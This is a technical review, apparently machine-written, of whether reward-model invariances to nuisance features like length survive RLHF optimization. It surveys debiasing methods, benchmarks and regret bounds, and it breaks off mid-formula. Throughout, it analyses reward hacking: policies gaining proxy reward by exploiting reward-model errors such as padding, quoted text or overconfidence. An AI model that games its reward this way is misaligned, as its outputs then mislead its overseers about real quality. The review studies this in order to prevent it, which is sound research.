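# Do Reward Model Invariances Survive When a Policy Searches for High Reward?

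## Reward models, nuisance features and what optimization does to them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number as a proxy for the response's quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model, called the "policy", then learns to write responses that score high.

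People's choices between responses correlate with features that have little to do with quality, such as length or flattery. Reward models learn these correlations, and researchers have devised many ways to train them out. This training uses a fixed set of responses, but the policy writes new ones, and optimization favours those that score highest. So even if length doesn't affect a reward model's scores on the fixed set, it might affect them on the responses the policy learns to write.

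### From comparisons to scores

Why comparisons at all? Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the practical reason: people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Each item of data is a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual model of the choice, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

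$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

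over the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole thing on this loss.

The formula has no term for quality. Any property of the text that helps predict the annotators' choices lowers the loss, and length often helps. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets and found that the longer response was preferred slightly more than half the time in each. The reward models trained on these datasets favored length much more strongly. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, a set of long-form answers to questions, and 0.55 and 0.67 on the other two.

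### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: sample $n$ responses from the starting policy, score them all and keep the top one. No weights change, but the responses that come out follow a different distribution from the ones that went in. The standard measure of that difference is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

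where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy. Many papers put the KL divergence of best-of-n at exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never passes $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however large $n$ gets. The formula is close when every single response is improbable enough that the $n$ samples rarely repeat, so for long texts it usually does little harm.

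Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective pays for reward and charges for distance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the start. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

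with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the old policy, reweighted by the exponential of the score. The exponential is steep. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores half a point above another has its relative odds multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148, so a response that began a hundred times rarer than its rival ends up the more common of the two. The size of a score gap therefore matters as well as its direction. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair of responses and still produce different policies, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

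Actual training only approximates this solution. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of responses that beat a learned baseline and clips its objective to remove the incentive for large updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the learned baseline. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it subtracts the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This division can cancel the benefit of weakening a reward model's preference for longer responses. If the slope of score on length falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the responses in a group differ in nothing else that affects the score, their normalized scores stay the same and training favors the longer ones as strongly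 as before.

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with their length-biased reward models. On WebGPT, the average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they compared outputs of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward that depended on length alone. Language models acting as judges preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the real reward model. These judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples gave longer text than the length-only training did and won only 48% of the time.

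### What it means to ignore a feature

Length here is a nuisance feature, a property that should not affect the score but that correlates with the preference labels. A reward model is invariant to length if

$$r(x,y) = r(x,y')$$

whenever $y$ and $y'$ answer the same prompt and differ only in length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write the same idea in the language of causality. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response as they would have been had the feature taken the value $z$; invariance then requires $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. (Elsewhere in reward learning, for example in the work of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, "invariance" refers to changes to a reward function that leave the best policy the same.)

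The phrase "differ only in length" is ambiguous, since a longer answer may also contain more, which sometimes makes it better. The nuisance feature is padding, meaning the same content in more words. A reward model that ignores padding should still assign a higher reward for an extra relevant fact.

If the reward model were exactly invariant to padding, a concise answer and a padded version of it would get the same score. The exponential in the closed-form solution would then multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds would be the same as under the starting policy. The optimized policy might still write longer answers on average if high-scoring content takes more space, but padding itself would not increase its reward.

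Nobody trains on the exact condition for all responses, because the pairs are hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 100-token response, for which someone would have to produce a 50-token version that is otherwise the same. They use a weaker condition, that the score be statistically independent of length, and add a penalty that pushes the reward model towards it. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also state that their goal is to make the score independent of a set of "non-causal factors" that includes length. Other training methods use edited pairs or separate outputs for length and quality.

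Invariance implies independence, but not the reverse. Suppose a reward model gives one point to long answers about history and short answers about algebra, and zero to everything else. On a dataset with equal numbers of each combination of length and subject, long and short answers have the same distribution of scores. Yet switching any answer from long to short, or from short to long, changes its score, and a policy trained on this reward would learn to pad its answers to history questions.

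The example also shows that independence depends on the dataset as well as the reward model, because changing the mix of topics removes it. A reward model's audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses used to test it, and the test can show invariance only on that set.

### How optimization leaves the audit set behind

The policy-induced distribution is the distribution of responses that a policy produces after optimization. Any response that had zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability, because the solution above only multiplies the starting probabilities. But a language model gives some small probability to an enormous range of texts, and multiplying by an exponential can make a one-in-a-million response common.

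The shift is easy to see in response length. In one of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, made up of synthetic dialogues, the responses averaged 45 tokens, while the policy's responses after PPO averaged 94. On the other two datasets, output lengths before and after training barely overlapped. A reward model that ignored length would not push the policy toward longer responses as such, though it would still push the policy toward whatever raises its scores.

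According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), high scores tend to go along with real quality early in training. Stronger optimization then tends to move the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. The preference data do not determine what the scores should be in these regions. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models that perform similarly on their training distribution can give sharply different scores once the policy has moved off it.

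Selecting for high reward makes a reward model's errors more harmful than an ordinary change of data does. The learned score, or proxy reward, is the true reward (the quality it is meant to measure) plus an error. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward therefore favours both high true reward and errors that raise the score. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy reward is error. A random new batch of text would contain the reward model's mistakes at their natural rate, but optimization concentrates on the ones that raise the score.

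That is why people compare optimizing against a reward model to an attack. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that when one model supplies the training signal for another, the second model's training objective includes exploiting the first. This requires no intent, and the "adversary" may simply be gradient descent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does it deliberately, training a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly but that are unlike that model's usual inputs. The ordinary RLHF objective has no term that rewards unfamiliar responses, so the policy moves toward them only when their reward outweighs the KL penalty.

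A reward model's scores can show almost no dependence on length across its audit set even if extra words still raise the score for one rare kind of response, such as an answer that ends by restating itself as a numbered list. Such answers hardly occur in the audit set, so they hardly affect the measured dependence on length. If they score well, however, optimization will make the policy more likely to produce them.

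### Three ways it can turn out

In the good case, length still doesn't affect the reward model's scores on the policy's own responses, and the responses get better. In the second case, the invariance breaks, as with the numbered lists, and the reward model again scores longer responses higher on a kind of text that was absent from its training data. In the third, the invariance holds, but the policy raises its score through some other error, such as higher scores for confident phrasing. Lamparth and colleagues call this last pattern bias substitution when removing one bias leads the policy to exploit another. Both failures can be cases of reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of improving quality. Both can also lead to overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

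The score goes up in all of these cases, so it can't separate them. Average length can't either, since it may rise because the answers contain more. The most direct check on the invariance is to take responses that the optimized policy wrote, pad or trim them without changing the content, and score both versions. Because the edits will be imperfect, a small change in score is only weak evidence that the invariance has failed, while a large, consistent change is strong evidence. The other two measurements are the change in true reward and the drift in nuisance features that nobody targeted, which Lamparth and colleagues use as the basis for their classification.

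| Outcome | Score when only length changes, on the policy's responses | True reward | Other nuisance features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance holds, quality rises | Same | Rises | Steady |
| Invariance breaks | Different | Often falls, may rise | May or may not drift |
| Invariance holds, policy exploits another error | Same | Flat or falls | At least one drifts |

Real results will not always fit a row of the table. True reward can rise while another feature drifts, so that the gain hides a new problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call "contaminated success". True reward can also fall without any drift if the length correction has removed credit for substance as well as padding.

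Their own experiment combines these measurements. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO and subtracted a fixed penalty per token from the reward model's score. The largest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, without changing accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty stayed at the starting level on both measures, so the penalty caused these changes, not RLHF itself.

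Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful substitution, with overconfidence replacing length. That is plausible, but overcorrection may also have contributed. A per-token penalty can make a reward model prefer short answers instead of making it indifferent to length, and some of the lost accuracy may come from having less room to answer. The rise in confidence suggests substitution, but at 0.04 it is small compared with the fall in accuracy. A measure of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, showed no significant change, but this rules out only that one alternative, and the policy could still have drifted along a feature that nobody measured.

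## How invariances are trained and how fixed test sets measure them

Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty is about the simplest correction possible. Its users choose a feature, in this case length, and subtract a set amount from the reward for each unit of it. Other methods change the preference data, the layers that produce the score, or the scores of a finished reward model. These methods differ most in how much users must know about a nuisance feature before they can remove it.

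### Adding pairs to the preference data

Both responses in an ordinary preference pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model can learn to compare them while ignoring the prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, always choosing the longer one gives 80% accuracy. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) addresses this by shuffling the dataset twice to give each prompt four off-topic responses from other prompts, alongside its own two. When a pair contains one of the prompt's own responses and an off-topic one, the prompt's own response is labeled as preferred, even if annotators originally rejected it. Pairs of off-topic responses are labeled as ties. Since off-topic responses are as long and as heavily formatted as any others, length and formatting now predict the label less well.

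Each original pair yields 14 new ones. Liu and colleagues took a random half of these and kept the pairs that an ordinary reward model misjudged by at least 0.2 in probability, which increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

This method works without anyone naming the nuisance features, but only if those features don't depend on the prompt, as with length and bold type. It can't handle agreement with the user's opinion, because that opinion is no longer there once the response is moved to another prompt.

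Training on these pairs need not remove every causal effect of such features on the predicted preference, although Liu and colleagues also argue that it does. For example, a reward model could give a bonus for length only to on-topic responses. It would score two off-topic responses equally and rank on-topic responses above off-topic ones, which fits every added label, but it would still favor longer responses in the original pairs. Real networks may not learn this rule.

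*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds training pairs showing what counts as quality as well as what doesn't. For each question, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists five attributes that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on one attribute, or the rejected answer to be better on one. The rewrite is meant to change nothing else, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

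Such rewrites drag other features along, since a clearer answer is often a longer one. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Write $\Delta_{wl}$ for the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{12}$ for the score gap in a tied pair. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_{12}) - \log\sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big]$$

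with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. (The published formula has an extra minus sign on the tie term, which would push tied scores apart. The paper's text makes clear that the aim is a gap near zero.)

One of the paper's examples shows how the two terms work together. A user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat, and the version degraded for clarity leaves this out, which also makes it shorter. Suppose the reward model scores them 1.5 and 1.0. The gap is 0.5, the preference term is 0.474, and a training step will widen the gap. If the same two answers are paired with a question about boiling eggs, the reward model might score them −1 and −3 because it favors longer text. The gap is then 2 and the tie term is 1.127. The slope of the tie term is $\sigma(2) - \tfrac12 = 0.38$, so a training step will narrow this gap.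 If training brings the gaps to 2 and 0, the two terms become 0.127 and 0.693, and their total falls from 1.601 to 0.820. The tie term can't go below $\log 2$, or 0.693, which it reaches when the gap is zero and each answer has a probability of one half.

From this, the reward model learns to reward the explanation under the question about global warming and to give no credit for its extra words under the question about eggs. As with Liu and colleagues' pairs, the tie doesn't directly teach the model how to treat padding in an on-topic answer. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that do, by having a language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its own style, and labeling the two as tied under the original question. This is much closer to the definition of invariance, but the rewrites didn't match the content perfectly.

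Crome needs a list of quality attributes, which a language model writes, and anything left off that list counts as spurious. Its developers say it needs no list of spurious features, which is true in the narrow sense that nobody supplies one. For the global warming question, the list was accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, although format and length are the paper's own standard examples of spurious features. Format arguably belongs on the list here, because the user asked for a table. Conciseness is more of a problem. The version degraded for conciseness is the same answer with padding, and it is labeled as worse, so the reward model trains directly on length and learns to penalize it instead of ignoring it. A list of quality attributes may well be easier to write than a list of spurious features, but any mistake in it goes straight into the labels.

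### Separating the nuisance inside the model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, name their target outright: it is length. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, on top of one shared network. One gives a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and the sum of the two has to predict the annotators' choices. An additional loss,

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

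where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch and $L$ is the number of tokens, pushes the quality score's correlation with length to zero and the length score's correlation to one. A further term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. After training, the length head goes in the bin.

On Vicuna-7B, with about 22,000 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, the *ODIN* reward model's quality score, which is meant to be independent of length, had a correlation of −0.03 with length. But the model still agreed with annotators far more often when they preferred the longer response (82.4% of test pairs) than when they preferred the shorter one (45.4%). The baseline's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that *ODIN*'s quality score ranked the longer response first in about 73% of pairs,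 compared with about 78% for the baseline.

A score can have no correlation with length yet favor the longer of two responses to the same prompt 73% of the time. The correlation pools responses to all prompts, so differences between prompts can cancel out a preference for length within each prompt. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more, but 73% is higher than the annotators' own rate. Policy optimization compares responses to the same prompt, so the 73% is more relevant than the pooled correlation.

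PRISM, from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handles several features at once. The theory treats changes such as lengthening a response as a group, in the mathematical sense of a set of reversible transformations. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and averaging one over all the transformed versions of both inputs gives a similarity that the transformations can't affect. Nobody can compute that average for text, so the practical version measures the features instead. With $\Phi_j(y)$ for the value of feature $j$ in response $y$, it uses

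$$K(y_w,y_l) = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1 K(y_w,y_l)\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2.$$

If the two responses are alike in length, tone and other nuisance features, $K$ is near 1 and the reward model needs a larger score gap to reach the same loss. Training therefore gives slightly more weight to pairs that these features can't explain. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. The other term penalizes correlation within a batch, as *ODIN* does, and has the same limitation.

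PRISM needs a way to measure each feature. Ye and colleagues count characters for length, use the ratio of distinct words to total words for lexical diversity, and ask GPT-4o to rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Including helpfulness is strange because, if the penalty treats it like the other features, it pushes the reward away from something the reward should track.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid relying on named features. Their encoder turns the network's internal summary of a response, $h$, into two random vectors, a "causal" one $z^c$ and a "non-causal" one $z^{nc}$. The reward head sees only $z^c$. A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ carries, and a decoder has to reconstruct $h$ from both vectors, so information that doesn't help predict preferences tends to end up in $z^{nc}$. A second, adversarial head learns to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$.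 A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of this head's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep information that predicts preferences out of $z^{nc}$.

The objective does not distinguish a feature that causes preferences from one that merely predicts them. Length, for example, predicts the annotators' choices, so the adversarial head could use it, and training should push the encoder to remove it from $z^{nc}$. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct $h$, so length should end up in $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. The limit on information in $z^c$ may keep out weak predictors, but a strong spurious predictor should get through.

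Yet the method did well on a test with such a predictor. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test pairs, 30% of each kind of response had the phrase. The standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the planted phrase, while the factored model's was only 1.7 points lower. On math solutions, the factored model's average score also stayed nearly flat as length varied. The paper's theory doesn't explain these results. The paper describes the planted phrase as sycophantic, but it is a stock opening that doesn't express agreement with the user, so the test is weak evidence about real sycophancy.

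### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining isn't always necessary. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that the score is a sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length,

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|),$$

and estimate the bias from a batch of scored responses. For each length they fit a small linear regression to the scores of responses of similar length, with more weight on the nearest ones, and refit several times with less weight on outliers. This procedure is called LOESS or LOWESS. The fitted curve gives the typical score at each length, and the correction subtracts it.

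Suppose responses of about 2,000 characters typically score 3.0 and responses of about 500 characters typically score 1.0. Before the correction, a long response that scores 3.5 beats a short one that scores 2.0. The correction subtracts the typical score for each length, which leaves the long response with 0.5 and the short one with 1.0, so the short one now ranks higher.

The method needs no labels and processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. It assumes that true quality doesn't vary with length on average. Where longer answers are better, the correction removes reward that reflects their quality.

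Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model's internal activations instead. For length, they collected concise correct answers to grade-school math problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to an average of 477. They ran both sets through the reward model and recorded $h$, here the final vector from which it computes the score. The average $h$ for padded answers minus the average for concise ones, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$. The correction removes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

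$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose the score is a linear function of $h$ with weights $w$, and padding an answer changes $h$ by $a\,p + e$, where $e$ is at right angles to $p$. Padding then changes the score by $a\,(w\cdot p) + w\cdot e$ without the correction and by $w\cdot e$ with it. The correction is complete only when padding moves the activations in the same direction for every kind of answer, or when the leftover part doesn't affect the score. Fein and colleagues report that their directions also reduce bias on data unlike the pairs that produced them. This is encouraging, but a policy can produce answers that differ from those pairs even more than this data does.

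They tested five reward models. An unbiased model would score a correct answer above an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. An older model based on DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones were less accurate, apparently because their developers had gone too far in curating the training data against verbosity. The correction narrowed the gap in both cases. It also reduced a bias against hedged answers. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. The correction also reduced position bias, a preference that depends on the order of the answer options. It did not reduce sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models, presumably because no single direction captures them. Each feature needs its own set of contrasting pairs, so a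 feature that nobody has thought of can still affect the score.

### What the standard tests measure

Most of these papers report accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the preferred response higher, and its overall score is the average over four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Fein and colleagues used its successor, RewardBench 2, to check whether their correction had side effects, and found no significant loss of accuracy. RM-Bench covers chat, math, code and safety at three levels of difficulty. Its responses differ subtly in content and vary in style in ways that can mislead a reward model.

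reWordBench comes closest to a direct test of invariance. Wu and colleagues, who designed it in 2025, took the RewardBench pairs and applied 28 transformations that should leave the correct ranking alone. Some are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or appending "and true is true". Others imitate ordinary noise, through paraphrase, translation into Spanish and back, or typing errors. A last group targets code, math and safety prompts, for example by adding the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program. The original data were not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the test from the description and reported results on 23 transformations.

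| Method | Base model | Test | Standard reward model, % | With the method, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| Crome, Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | RewardBench | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Crome, Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 78.2 | 83.2 |
| Crome, Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | reWordBench | 60.0 | 72.7 |
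| PRISM, Ye and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | RewardBench | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| Factored representation, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five unfamiliar math sets | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Factored representation, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Four unfamiliar dialogue sets | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Two heads, *ODIN* | Vicuna-7B | OpenAssistant test pairs | 70.1 | 69.2 |

The Crome rows are for reward models that compare two responses directly. With the same Gemma model, versions that score each response separately rose from 79.1% to 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues applied their length correction to 33 existing reward models, raising RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average. They fitted the curve to the benchmark's own 5,970 responses, without using the labels, so the gain measures the correction on the same responses used to fit it, and a new set of responses would need a new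 curve.

The gains are real but not very stable. When Srivastava and colleagues retrained RRM on a smaller dataset with the same base model, it gained 1.3 points instead of the original 3.5. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Safety rose by 5 points and Reasoning fell by 4, but in the replication Safety fell and Reasoning rose. On RM-Bench, PRISM averaged 71.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, just ahead of the next model's 70.1%, but it scored only 46.9% on the hardest level, where random guessing would score 50%. On those pairs, misleading cues still outweigh the content slightly more often than not.

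The reWordBench results are more informative about invariance. On held-out pairs from the dataset that supplied the training data, the standard reward model, RRM and Crome all scored between 74% and 75.2%, with Crome last. On reWordBench they scored 60.0%, 64.7% and 72.7% respectively. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, and may even be lower for an invariant reward model, because the held-out labels contain the same correlations as the training labels. Crome's training included none of reWordBench's transformations, which supports the claim that it generalizes beyond features anyone listed. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT instead of Gemini to write the attributes and rewrites, Crome's reWordBench accuracy fell to 67.9%, so a good part of the gain depends on which language model writes them. The variant with ties between on-topic answers did best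 on reWordBench, while the one with off-topic ties did best on RewardBench, which fits the suspicion that off-topic ties leave some sensitivity to style.

### What the tests leave out

All of these benchmarks record only which response scores higher, but a policy's training also depends on the size of the gap.

Rankings can also hide a broken invariance completely, because many of reWordBench's transformations change both responses in the same way. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any response in quotation marks. If both responses are in quotation marks, the bonus cancels, the ranking stays the same, and the reward model passes. But a policy trained on that reward model would soon learn to put everything in quotation marks. To catch this, a test has to edit a response and compare its score with the original's, or edit only one response in the pair, as with the "# bad" comments.

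Fixed test sets cover only the features their designers thought to include, and most of the attention goes to length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured sycophancy by planting a flattering phrase in part of the training data, and had few methods to compare with because most others target length or have no public code. A planted phrase is also an easy case because its wording never changes, whereas real flattery takes many forms and depends on the user's views.

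Finally, a fixed test can miss rare triggers like the numbered-list answers described earlier. If one ordinary response in 10,000 gets a large undeserved bonus, a random sample of 5,970 responses, the size of RewardBench, has about a 55% chance of containing no such response.

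## Theory: what a fixed dataset can and cannot guarantee

Suppose training has removed nearly all of a reward model's sensitivity to style, so that the effect of style on the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This hardly matters for a random pair of responses, since a gap of 0.05 moves the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. But selecting for high scores can magnify the effect of style.

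### How selection magnifies a small error

Suppose best-of-n chooses among 1,000 equally good responses. Their rewards differ only by the style effect, so the response with the largest style effect wins. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winner's undeserved bonus averages about 0.05 × 3.24 = 0.16.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same mathematics to auctions, hiring panels and model selection, and extends it to candidates that differ in quality. The winner's expected error is then

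$$\sigma_e\sqrt{1-\lambda}\; m_n$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error, $\lambda$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the style bonus of the winner shrinks to 0.008, because quality almost always decides who wins. If quality varies as little as the style effect does, the bonus is 0.11. So a small leftover bias does most of its harm on prompts where the responses are about equally good. GRPO makes those prompts worse, because dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches gaps of 0.05 into gaps of about 1.

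*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a similar formula for models that choose among proposed changes and identifies the effect as the "optimizer's curse" of Smith and Winkler (2006).

If the errors are normally distributed, searching harder adds little. Drawing a million samples instead of a thousand would only raise the bonus from 0.16 to 0.24. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a general version of this. If rewards under the starting policy have tails that fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's, the gain in average reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The same argument works for the error alone. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9, so its average bonus is at most $0.05\sqrt{2 \times 5.9}$, or 0.17.

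The standard deviation by itself guarantees nothing of the kind. Imagine that one response in 10,000 gets an undeserved bonus of 5 points and the rest get none. The standard deviation is again 0.05. But if the responses score the same otherwise, the KL-regularized policy with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the relative odds of the lucky ones by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and ends up producing them 69% of the time. The average bonus is then 3.4 points. With normal errors of the same standard deviation it would be 0.005. (Errors with truly heavy tails are worse still.)

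### Low average error, high regret

Regret is the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produced. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that for any fixed level of average error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They also proved that for any given data distribution that covers every possible response, a low enough average error guarantees low regret.

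An example with a single prompt shows why both are true. True rewards range from 0 to 1, and a response with true reward 0 appears in the data with probability 0.0001. A reward model that gives this response 1.1 and scores every other response correctly has an average error of 0.00011. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response will pick this one, so its regret is 1, the worst possible.

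In the other direction, if the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on a response with probability $D(y)$ can't exceed $\varepsilon / D(y)$. Regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ divided by the probability of the rarest response. This guarantee is useless for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and the average error would have to be even smaller for the bound to be useful.

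More test data from the same source doesn't fix this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example from outside language modeling. Past treatments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes. The line can be very accurate on average, including on held-out data, but it predicts the best outcome at exactly 1, where the real outcome is zero.

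*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is now the average squared error under the starting policy. The construction uses a response with probability at least $3/n$, so $n$ samples contain it more than 95% of the time. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 1000$, the bound is 0.27. Quadrupling the number of samples doubles the bound, whereas the bonus from normal errors would rise only from 0.16 to 0.18.

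*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that a high win rate under the learned score does not show that the selected sample is better. The sample with the highest learned score out of 1,000 will outscore a fresh sample 99.9% of the time, even if its quality is no higher.

A KL penalty only partly restores the guarantee. For a response of probability $p$ to become as common as all the others together, it needs a reward bonus of about $\beta \log(1/p)$ over them. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.0001$, that bonus is 0.92 points, which adds 0.00009 to the average error. With $p = 10^{-8}$, the bonus doubles but adds only 0.00000002. Overrating a response therefore shows up less in the data when the response is rarer. Fluri and colleagues proved that low error and high regret can occur together under KL regularization too.

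Stronger conditions restore guarantees. One is that the learned scores lie in a range of limited width $W$. The KL-regularized policy then can't multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{W/\beta}$, so the average error under the new policy is at most $e^{W/\beta}$ times the average error under the old policy. For $W = 1$, this factor is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, but it rises to 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, which is usually too large for the bound to be useful.

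Another is a small KL divergence combined with a bounded error. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if the error always lies in an interval of width $M$, then the gap between proxy and true reward grows by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

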